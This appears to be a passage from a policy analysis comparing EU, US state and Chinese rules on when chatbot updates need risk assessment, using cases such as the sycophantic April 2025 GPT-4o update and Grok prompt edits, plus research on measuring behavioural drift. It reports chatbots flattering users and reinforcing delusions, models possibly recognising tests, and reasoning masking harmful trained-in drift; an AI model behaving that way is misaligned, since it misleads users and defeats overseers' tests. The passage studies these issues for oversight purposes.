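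This reveals a weakness in self-assessment that is largely separate from the meaning of "critical". If a company leaves a chatbot out of its description of the service, it never asks whether a change to the chatbot is critical. The investigation concerns Grok's functions on X and the resulting images, and the Commission's announcement does not mention the 2025 edits to Grok's system prompt. But a finding that Grok is part of X or a related system would make it harder for X to ignore such edits in future.

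The investigation was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The DSA sets no deadline for such proceedings, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out. In May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to adequately assess the risks of illegal products, 19 months after opening proceedings. At the same pace, the Commission would decide X's case in August 2027, by which time Grok may have had several new models and many new prompts.

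### When ChatGPT's duties begin

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated as one. Reports disagreed about when the extra duties would start. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave the end of November, PPC Land the end of December, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* the end of January 2027.

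The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". This matches Article 33(6), under which the duties apply from four months after the company is notified of the decision. If OpenAI was notified on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December and the duties begin at the turn of the year. Each day's delay in notification would move the start a day later.

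OpenAI must complete its first assessment by the date the duties begin. Until then, the DSA does not require it to assess critical changes to ChatGPT before release, so it had no such duty when it moved users to GPT-6 in October. The first assessment will still have to consider the service as it stands when the assessment is done. If the first audit takes a year, the public may not see the results until spring 2028.

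### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

The Commission's documents do not settle this, and there are good arguments on both sides. OpenAI's statement to PYMNTS referred only to "ChatGPT search". According to Search Engine Journal, the 159.1 million monthly users who put ChatGPT over the threshold are users of its search function. The Commission has based other designations on part of a service. It designated WhatsApp because of the number of people using Channels, its broadcasting feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it designated Snapchat as a social network and not as a messaging service.

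On the other hand, the European Commission named ChatGPT as a whole. In its full press release, the Commission calls ChatGPT "a hybrid service" that answers prompts, "including by searching the web". The Commission also claims the power to examine the functions behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, in which case OpenAI would have to assess the chat function's risks too.

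The broader reading seems better, because users don't switch between two products when ChatGPT searches the web. Someone may ask about a symptom, receive an answer based on web pages, and then discuss their fears for an hour without another search. Assessing only the first reply would be strange. But until the Commission or a court decides, OpenAI can argue for the narrower reading.

If the same model writes replies with and without search, an update that makes it more flattering also affects search, because the model determines which findings a reply stresses and whether it contradicts the user. OpenAI would then have to consider the update even on the narrow reading. The two readings would differ most for an instruction that applies only when search is off. Sycophancy may do much of its harm in those conversations, because users often discuss their plans and relationships without needing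 the web.

The route to designation also depends on how a company packages its chatbot. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is. A companion app with no search function and no public posts might count as neither an online platform nor a search engine, even if its users become very attached to it.

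### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's term "substantial modification" applies mainly to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 3(23), a change qualifies only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. A system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment.

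For example, suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and edits the prompt to give more weight to confident writing. If the edit makes the rankings less accurate or introduces bias, it may affect compliance and count as a substantial modification. The same edit would not count if the company had described it and its effects in the original assessment. Because this definition doesn't depend on the size of the edit, it suits prompts better than one based on computing power.

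However, a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so the maker can change its persona without triggering this duty. A business that builds a recruitment tool on the chatbot may have the duty instead, and would then depend on the chatbot's maker to tell it about changes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. The amendments did not change the definition of "substantial modification".

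The July regulation also clarifies that systems already on the market when the rules begin can stay there without meeting the new requirements until there is "any significant change to the design". The rule for medical devices with old European certificates works in much the same way. This kind of exemption gives a company a reason to leave a flawed system as it is, or to describe a repair as insignificant.

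The DSA and the AI Act now overlap for ChatGPT. Under the July regulation, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI Act compliance for AI systems that are designated search engines or form part of one. The regulation's recitals call the DSA's risk assessment, risk-reduction and audit duties "the first point of entry" for examining such systems, so OpenAI's DSA report will be important under both laws. But according to the recitals, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which may limit the report's usefulness for enforcing the AI Act.

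Article 5 of the AI Act applies whether or not a system has changed. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A persona designed to exploit lonely users might break this rule. OpenAI's April update probably did not, because nobody seems to have intended its flattery to manipulate users.

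### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how companies can follow them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

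Before placing such a model on the market, a signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that reasoning. The code's examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities or behavioral tendencies, and a material change in how the model is used or built into other systems. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release.

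This rule comes closer than the others to the timing that supporters of pre-release assessment want, and it accounts for changes in behaviour that come without a new model name. The difficulty is its scope, because the code requires signatories to examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

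A chatbot that tells millions of people their plans are brilliant distorts some beliefs, but hardly as part of a strategy. A rise in persuasive power, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured between two versions of GPT-4o, is closer to what the code describes. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A company could treat sycophancy as one of these, but a company that wanted to avoid the work could argue that individual conversations don't add up to a systemic risk.

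The Commission also uses a numerical definition of a modified model, but to decide who is responsible for the model. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that alters someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The threshold is useful for that purpose, but it would be a poor guide to which changes affect users, because a system prompt edit takes no training and light persona training takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. When the original company keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as part of the same model's lifecycle.

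### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Outsiders can then compare companies' definitions and criticise weak ones, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. But a company could define a substantial modification as one that significantly raises a model's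 ability to help build weapons, and then make its chatbot far more flattering without publishing a new report.

The required assessments would not help much with sycophancy either. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain events, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If a chatbot harmed 60 people in 60 separate conversations, the harm would not come from a single incident of the kind covered.

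New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, including the duty to report on substantially modified models. The main difference is the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and generally 15 days in California. Neither law requires companies to wait for approval or to assess how a new persona affects ordinary users.

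### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules are more relevant because they regulate AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026.

The draft required a provider to carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial regulator in several situations, including when it launched a human-like service, added related functions, or used new technology that caused a major change in the service. A provider also needed an assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment had to cover how long people used the service, how the provider identified users at risk, and how it responded to emergencies. The draft also barred providers from designing services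 with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them addicted.

These are the right subjects for an assessment of a companion chatbot. The trigger is less suitable, because a provider can make its chatbot more possessive or flattering by editing a sentence, without adding any new technology or function. The regulator could still intervene under a broader clause about possible risks to the public interest or people's rights, but providers would find it hard to predict when it would do so.

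The Chinese approach also shows a danger in reporting persona changes to a government. The same measures restrict political content, and a regulator that reads reports on a chatbot's character can pressure the company to change the chatbot's opinions. This is a serious objection to any duty that gives officials broad discretion. A law could reduce the danger by limiting the reports to specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or endorsing delusions, and by requiring the regulator to publish the changes it asks a company to make.

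### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, a bipartisan group of about 40 US attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". State attorneys general enforce laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the group warned that harmful outputs could break existing laws.

The letter asked companies to test models for these outputs before offering them to the public. It also asked for recall procedures, independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's permission, and direct notice to users exposed to harmful chatbot outputs. Finally, it asked companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. That separation might have made a difference at OpenAI in April 2025.

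The letter describes the problem more exactly than any other document compared here. But it is only a request that companies commit to the safeguards by 16 January 2026, and it creates no new legal duty. To enforce it, an attorney general would have to sue under an existing law and persuade a court that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive. The letter could help, because a company that received it would struggle to claim it had not been warned about sycophancy.

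### How the triggers compare

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Who assesses | Who sees the result | Persona or prompt edit covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | A function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks | Before deployment, and yearly | The company, with a yearly outside audit | The Commission and national regulator; later the public | Only if it counts as a function and a critical impact is likely |
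| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Before the changed system is put into use, once the rules apply | The company or an outside body | Authorities, on request | Not for most general chatbots |
| EU code of practice | A change that undermines the case that systemic risks are acceptable | Before release, if the change is deliberate | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | The AI Office | Persona training possibly, prompt edits rarely |
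| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified" frontier model | Before or at release | The company | The public | Only if the company's own definition includes it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Before or at release, from January 2027 | The company | The public | Only if the company's own definition includes it |
| China's measures (as drafted) | A new human-like function, or a major change through new technology | On launch or major change | The company | The provincial regulator | A new companion probably, a small edit probably not |
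| Attorneys general's letter | Offering a model to the public | Before release | The company and independent auditors | The public, if auditors publish | Perhaps, but the letter is not binding |

The EU's consumer law on digital services, which can require notice of a change, is missing from the table because it doesn't require a documented assessment.

### Testing the words on the GPT-4o update

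None of these duties applied to OpenAI's April 2025 update, because the relevant provisions came later or did not yet cover ChatGPT. If the Commission had designated ChatGPT two years earlier, in August 2024, and the designation had covered ordinary chat, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the update was a functionality likely to have a critical impact.

OpenAI could have answered no to both parts. The update added no button or mode that users could see. The change to how ChatGPT saved memories looks more like a functionality, but the new reward signal was part of the model's training. OpenAI expected the effect on behaviour to be subtle, and its evaluations and A/B test looked good, so a compliance officer would have had little reason to consider a critical impact likely.

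The Commission could have challenged this afterwards by asking for documents about the testers' unease and arguing that OpenAI should have taken the risk more seriously. That might have led to a fine and more careful decisions in future, but the update would already have reached everyone.

The word "likely" makes a large difference. If OpenAI's staff had put the chance of serious harm at 10 per cent, they could reasonably have called harm unlikely and released the update without an assessment. A 10 per cent chance would be harder to dismiss under the FDA's rule for medical devices, which applies to changes that "could significantly affect" safety. When a service has hundreds of millions of users, a 10 per cent chance of serious harm is surely worth an assessment.

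The "substantial modification" test would not have covered the April update either, because ChatGPT was not a high-risk system. Even if it had been, the update did not change the chatbot's purpose, so OpenAI would have had to find that it affected compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy. OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so it had no result to show this. It also updated GPT-4o's personality often enough that it could have foreseen further updates and described them in its original assessment, which might have exempted the April update.

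The DSA's yearly assessment would have been more likely than either trigger to catch the problem with the April update. OpenAI would have had to consider how ChatGPT's design affected users' mental well-being, and training a model on users' approval is a design choice with a known risk. Article 35 then requires a company to reduce the risks it finds, and lists testing its algorithmic systems as a possible measure. The Commission could have pressed OpenAI to test every new version for sycophancy, including the April update, which nobody at the company had classified as critical.

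## What outsiders can detect, and the triggers they propose

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's weights or system prompt, but anyone can send a chatbot the same requests on two dates and compare the results. Researchers have tested OpenAI's models this way since at least 2023, and some now propose rules that would create a duty to act when tests measure a change in behaviour.

### Measuring a change

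Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give a simple formula for the comparison:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request from a test set, and g(x) is the outcome a version produces for it, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. D is the share of requests for which the two versions produce different outcomes. If the outcomes differ for 60 of 1,000 requests, D is 6 per cent.

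A different outcome may be an improvement, so Abbas and colleagues use the measure only to find requests for someone to inspect. They also warn that it does not detect changes in an answer's content. If a chatbot used to criticise a business plan and now praises it, D is zero because the chatbot answered both times. To detect sycophancy, a tester would have to define the outcomes as "endorses the plan" and "objects to it".

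The formula also doesn't account for the randomness in a model's replies. Suppose a chatbot endorses a doubtful plan in 80 per cent of runs. If a tester asks about the plan twice, the two replies will disagree 32 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), although the model hasn't changed. An update then raises the endorsement rate to 90 per cent. Replies from the old and new versions will disagree 26 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). D is therefore lower than when the tester compared the old version with itself, even though the chatbot has become more flattering.

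A tester should therefore run each version twice and subtract the average of the two versions' disagreement with themselves:

Excess = D(old, new) − [D(old, old) + D(new, new)] / 2

In the example, the new version disagrees with itself 18 per cent of the time, so the average for the two versions is 25 per cent and the excess is 1 point. For a yes-or-no outcome, the excess on any request is the square of the change in the probability of a yes, here 0.1 × 0.1. The measure is therefore good at finding requests on which a chatbot has reversed its answer, but poor at finding a slight shift in one direction across many requests. Comparing the endorsement rates directly is a better way to find such a shift.

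Outsiders must also collect their baseline before they know a change is coming, because they can run the old version twice only while the company still offers it.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early test, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. The researchers put the same questions to both versions of each model and measured how often the answers extracted from their replies differed. On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Some of that was randomness, since answers also differed when the researchers ran the same version twice, by 2.8 per cent for March and 7.0 per cent for June. Subtracting the average of those two rates leaves about 22 points that randomness does not explain. GPT-4 answered 97.6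 per cent of the same questions in March but only 22.1 per cent in June, often replying that it had no personal opinions.

Other results depended heavily on what the tester scored. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent between the March and June versions. Half of the test numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all the numbers composite, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only composite numbers. In programming, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and once the researchers removed them, 70 per cent of its programs passed, compared with 52 per cent in March. Developers would therefore have seen a large drop if their software ran the code directly, but an improvement if it stripped the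 marks first.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Some of those changes were probably noise, though Chen and colleagues conclude that the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

These models are long out of date. The study compared two date-stamped snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, so it shows how much one version can differ from the next, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed a version in secret.

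### One name, two results

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* comes closer to detecting a silent change. It concerns an alias that, according to OpenAI, pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot then used in ChatGPT. In August 2025, the SpiralBench benchmark tested the alias in 20-turn conversations. Another model played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed early signs of mania. A fixed version of GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. In early October, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere repeated the test with 14 of the original prompts.

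In August the harmful behaviours outweighed the helpful ones by about ten to one, but in October the balance was reversed, by a similar order of magnitude. An alias for GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to have caused the reversal. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the change precisely, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The change was an improvement for people in distress. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the scores whether new weights or different instructions caused it.

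It is also unclear how far ChatGPT users experienced the same change, because the API and the chat interface can behave differently. When the researchers tested both in October, GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 in the chat interface, where it also referred people to outside help about 40 times as strongly. An outsider who tests only the API, as most researchers do, may therefore miss a change that affects the public or report one that doesn't. Testing the chat interface took much more work because research assistants copied every message by hand for 28 conversations.

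A model's behaviour may change even when its snapshot is fixed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch the same and varying the founder's name and university across 5,400 calls. In September 2025 the model recommended investing 0.47 standard deviations more when the founder had graduated from an elite university. A year later, with identical prompts, this premium was 0.37, and it was 0.38 when Facchini repeated the test after another five weeks. A premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero over the year, and was 0.07 in the repeat.

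The pattern of nine such effects changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. The 2025 replies also came without a record of which model produced them, so the only evidence that they came from this snapshot is the code that requested it. The result is suggestive, and it fits Anthropic's warning that routers, classifiers and sampling can change while the weights stay the same. It also matters for the law, because New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of AI hiring tools and lets them rely on it for up to a year. Facchini found that AI companies promise only zero to six months' notice of changes, so an employer could hold a valid audit of a model that no longer behaves as the auditor found. Facchini recommends that every reply include a record of the model version and that a change to the model, rather than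 a date, trigger a new audit.

Another of his results calls for caution about all such tests. In five weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 raised its premium for elite graduates from 0.71 to 0.88 with no change of name, and that increase did survive correction. But the second run switched between two quite different speeds partway through, and he repeated the test only once, so he could not say how much the model normally varies between runs.

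### How small a change can a test detect?

A test that finds no change is useful only if the tester knows how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tried to supply this figure. By disposition he means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, measured whether a model declines to gain more resources or influence than a task needs.

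Every version answered every question twice, to show how much results vary when the model has not changed. In 40 such comparisons, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The test wrongly signalled a change in two of the 40, which is the 5 per cent expected by chance. For a model that gave the desired answer about 95 per cent of the time, the test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points. For models with more variable answers, the change had to be at least about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than from the AI that classified their replies, so extra questions help more than a better classifier.

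Kaplan then deliberately created drift by training a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful and the model could reason before answering, it scored 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. In a follow-up experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, were enough to hide about four-fifths of the change.

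This could matter for default settings. A company might update a model's weights, find nothing wrong when testing it with reasoning on, then months later switch reasoning off for simple questions to save money. Each change could pass its own test, but switching reasoning off would expose the drift caused by the earlier update. A modest cut in reasoning effort seems less risky, since even a little reasoning hid most of the drift. The evidence comes from one small model and deliberately harmful training data, and Kaplan did not test closed models or companies' own updates. But it costs little to run a safety test at each level of reasoning that users may get.

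His preliminary run also shows that a single overall score can hide a large change in one behaviour. Harmful training lowered the overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but it lowered the score for self-interest by about 18. After that run he dropped sycophancy, among other dimensions. Sycophancy may be harder to grade than most. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two people's ratings of how strongly each reply referred the user to help correlated at 0.68, but their ratings of sycophancy correlated at only 0.21.

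### A scorecard for disclosure

A behavioural test can show that a model has changed, but only the company's records can show what changed. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on whether they publish enough to show this. Their 29 questions cover matters such as fixed version names, changelogs, notice before a model is retired, and whether outsiders may test it. One rater answered the questions from public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score.

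The average was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere scored 22 but had the highest percentage, because two questions did not apply to it, as it has no consumer chatbot. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently. Nobody knows how closely two raters would agree, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

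The total also gives some lesser matters more weight than the central one, which is whether outsiders can match the served model to its published evaluation. Allowing that match earns only one point, while a long notice period before retiring a model can earn three. None of the nine companies earned the point for matching. Seven of them publish numerical safety results, so the lack of any way to connect the tests to the product is a bigger problem than a lack of testing.

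In its report on GPT-5's safety tests, for example, OpenAI calls the tested models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a snapshot dated 7 August 2025, but OpenAI doesn't say in the report whether it tested that version. Anthropic comes closest to linking its tests to a released version. It says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Even so, customers have to trust Anthropic that the model answering them has the weights, prompt and classifiers that the company tested.

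Ordinary users know even less, because none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that companies could do better with existing technology. Replicate, a service that runs other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a kind of checksum, so a tester can later confirm that the files haven't changed. A chatbot company's hash would have to cover everything that shapes the replies, as would the signed fingerprint that Chan suggests for prompts. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct. A high score also doesn't show that a company makes few silent changes.

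### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

A capability trigger applies if an update moves a model's results on a set of benchmarks beyond a threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses in a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The company must then fully re-evaluate the model under the EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk.

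Under a drift trigger, a company must update the model's documentation if the model's replies to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold. Testers could convert the replies into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how much these have changed. They could also count how often replies still follow a required format.

A component trigger applies when the company changes any part of the system around the model's weights, such as the system prompt, a classifier or the routing. The company must then log the change and disclose it within a fixed period.

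Unlike the legal triggers, the component trigger doesn't require staff to predict whether an edit is important. They only need to know that they have edited the prompt. This trigger would have covered the edits to Grok's prompt and the lower default effort in Claude Code. It would also produce many trivial notices, but these could be kept in a log that researchers can search, without sending every notice to every user.

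Abraham and Bucknall leave the threshold for the drift trigger open. If it is too low, unchanged models will set it off. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points between servers running the same unmodified model. Testing more behaviours also makes a false alarm more likely. A company that tests eight, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, will flag an unchanged model about a third of the time if the errors are independent. This is a good reason to attach only a light duty to drift in general. A measure of distance also doesn't show whether a model has become kinder, terser or more deceptive.

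### Would the triggers have stopped the GPT-4o update?

The light duty is a weakness when the drift is harmful. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the update changed what the model refused or gave it a dangerous ability. The update might still have crossed a capability threshold for an unrelated reason, since OpenAI said it improved the model's science and mathematics. OpenAI would then have had to run a full evaluation, but that evaluation would probably have covered catastrophic risks and, like OpenAI's own safety tests, would not have measured flattery.

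The drift trigger would probably have applied if the test prompts had included people asking for advice or approval. OpenAI would then have had to update its documentation, but it could have written that replies had become warmer and more supportive and released the update the same day. So the three triggers as written would not have stopped the update.

They might still have helped indirectly. Testing a model for drift requires comparing its old replies with its new ones, which OpenAI's comparison of user ratings did not do. If staff had read the prompts whose replies had changed most, they might well have found the flattery, and the testers who thought the model felt slightly off would have had examples to show. But the comparison would have had to be run before release, and Abraham and Bucknall set no such deadline for the drift test. If OpenAI had run it a week after release, users would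 already have found the problem.

A small amendment would fix much of this. The capability trigger already includes a fixed set of safety tests, but counts only changes in refusals. If it also counted how often the model endorses plainly bad decisions or confirms delusions, a rise beyond the threshold would lead to a full evaluation instead of a note. The duty would also have to require the company to hold the update until it finishes the evaluation. Ordinary changes of style would still need only documentation.

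### Sorting updates by purpose

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the policy organisation The Future Society, proposes another way to sort changes, based on a review of companies' changelogs. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Examples include longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot, and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would need a simpler assessment or none. The Future Society also recommends that policymakers encourage updates that improve safety.

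The organisation also recommends clear thresholds for new assessments, standard public documentation for all model changes, and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour over time. The table compares its categories with the three triggers. Neither proposal was written with most of these cases in mind, so some entries are judgement calls.

| Change | Abraham and Bucknall | The Future Society |
|---|---|---|
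| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Drift: update the documentation | No clear category; comprehensive assessment if the memory changes count as a feature |
| Prompt edit to reduce GPT-4o's flattery | Component: log and disclose | Safety improvement: encourage |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Component: log and disclose | No clear category, since it traded quality for speed |
| "Politically incorrect" line in Grok's prompt | Component: log and disclose; full evaluation if refusals changed significantly | No clear category |
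| Same model in a new phone app | No duty, unless the app has its own prompt or filters | Comprehensive assessment |

The Future Society uses the GPT-4o rollback as its main example of why updates need attention. It also imagines a mental health assistant that starts echoing patients' wishes after its supplier updates the underlying model. Yet its scheme has no obvious category for a change in personality. The categories depend largely on an update's purpose, and the harm from the GPT-4o update in April 2025 was a side effect. A company could therefore describe such an update as a minor improvement and claim the exemption.

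The scheme does impose a stronger duty for the changes it covers, and companies can apply it early because they know they are adding a feature, such as web search, before they build it. A new app can also deserve an assessment even if the model stays the same, for example if the app attracts many more children. The category for safety improvements needs more care. When Replika removed erotic role-play to protect minors, the sudden change distressed some adults. A rule can let a company make such a fix immediately and still require it to check afterwards whom the fix hurt.

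### Gaming the tests

Any fixed test gives companies an incentive to raise their scores without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a company could tune a model to the reference prompts while its behaviour on other prompts drifts. This can happen without anyone intending it, because staff who know which 500 prompts can delay a release will naturally fix failures on those prompts first.

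They suggest replacing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but expect that neither will fully solve the problem. A new question has no earlier result to compare with unless the old version is still available, so testers could replace a fifth of the questions each quarter and measure drift on the rest. Private questions stop being private once someone uses them, because every prompt sent to a chatbot reaches the company's servers. A company that recognised a tester's account could study the prompts or give that account a better version. Testers can make this harder by using several ordinary accounts and rewording their questions. Using several accounts also helps when a company is running an A/B test, since one account may get only the old version.

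Models may also recognise tests. Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test, giving an average of about 6 out of 7. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, which is reassuring for accidental changes. He points out that this is not evidence about models that hide their behaviour on purpose, which his experiments did not include.

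### Terms that restrict testing

Outsiders may also need permission to test models. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, which scored among the highest for disclosure, bans using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building or supporting competing products. The three companies without such terms, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, all scored below average for disclosure, so the companies that reveal most about their models tend to have terms that could stop outsiders from checking.

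The count gives equal weight to explicit bans and clauses that a company might stretch, so it probably overstates the obstacle for academics. The only case of enforcement that Abraham and Bucknall describe was against a rival. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Researchers have published critical tests of most of these companies' models. Still, a clause can deter a small organisation whose work depends on continued access without ever being enforced, and a company would be most tempted to use it against an embarrassing result.

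Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. The notice should come after the test, because a company warned in advance can prepare for it. The condition about commercial aims needs care, because it could exclude professional auditors, who charge for their work.

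A safe harbour would give testers permission to test, but it would not give them access to the product most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* recommends that companies offer an API that behaves as much like the chat interface as possible. Researchers could then run thousands of conversations through it before and after an update. These could include conversations in which the chatbot's router switches to a different model, which researchers cannot currently test at scale through the API.

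## What review before release would cost

Any rule that holds back an update until someone has assessed it makes users wait longer for improvements and fixes, and staff have to do the assessments. Companies are also tempted to combine changes into large releases, whose effects are harder to trace. The size of these burdens depends mostly on how many changes need a review and how long each review takes.

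### How many reviews?

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society examined 143 changelog entries from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated October 2023 to January 2025, and judged that 61.1 per cent of the updates could increase systemic risk. That is about 87 updates in 16 months, so requiring a full review of each would have meant roughly 13 reviews a year per developer, on average.

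A single team that took four weeks over each review would be busy all year, and any further update would have to wait. With several teams, reviews could overlap. Each update would reach users four weeks later, but the company could release as many in a year as before. If each review took 90 days, the FDA's target for medical devices, each developer would have about three updates under review at any time.

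The work itself looks affordable for a large company. If each review took three people two weeks, 13 reviews would occupy fewer than two full-time staff. Running the tests would cost little by comparison. The testing plan described earlier for a personality update needs 8,800 conversations per version, which would cost $880 at an assumed 10 cents each. The staff costs would be a greater burden for a small developer.

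The estimate of 13 may be too high, because The Future Society's risky category includes bringing an existing model to a new platform. It may also be too low, because changelogs omit silent changes and companies may now release updates faster. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. A duty to review every technical change, however small, would require far more work. King reports in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* that British financial firms examined by their regulator each made an average of 35,000 changes to their live systems in 2019. Spending one hour on each change would take about 20 full-time staff at each firm.

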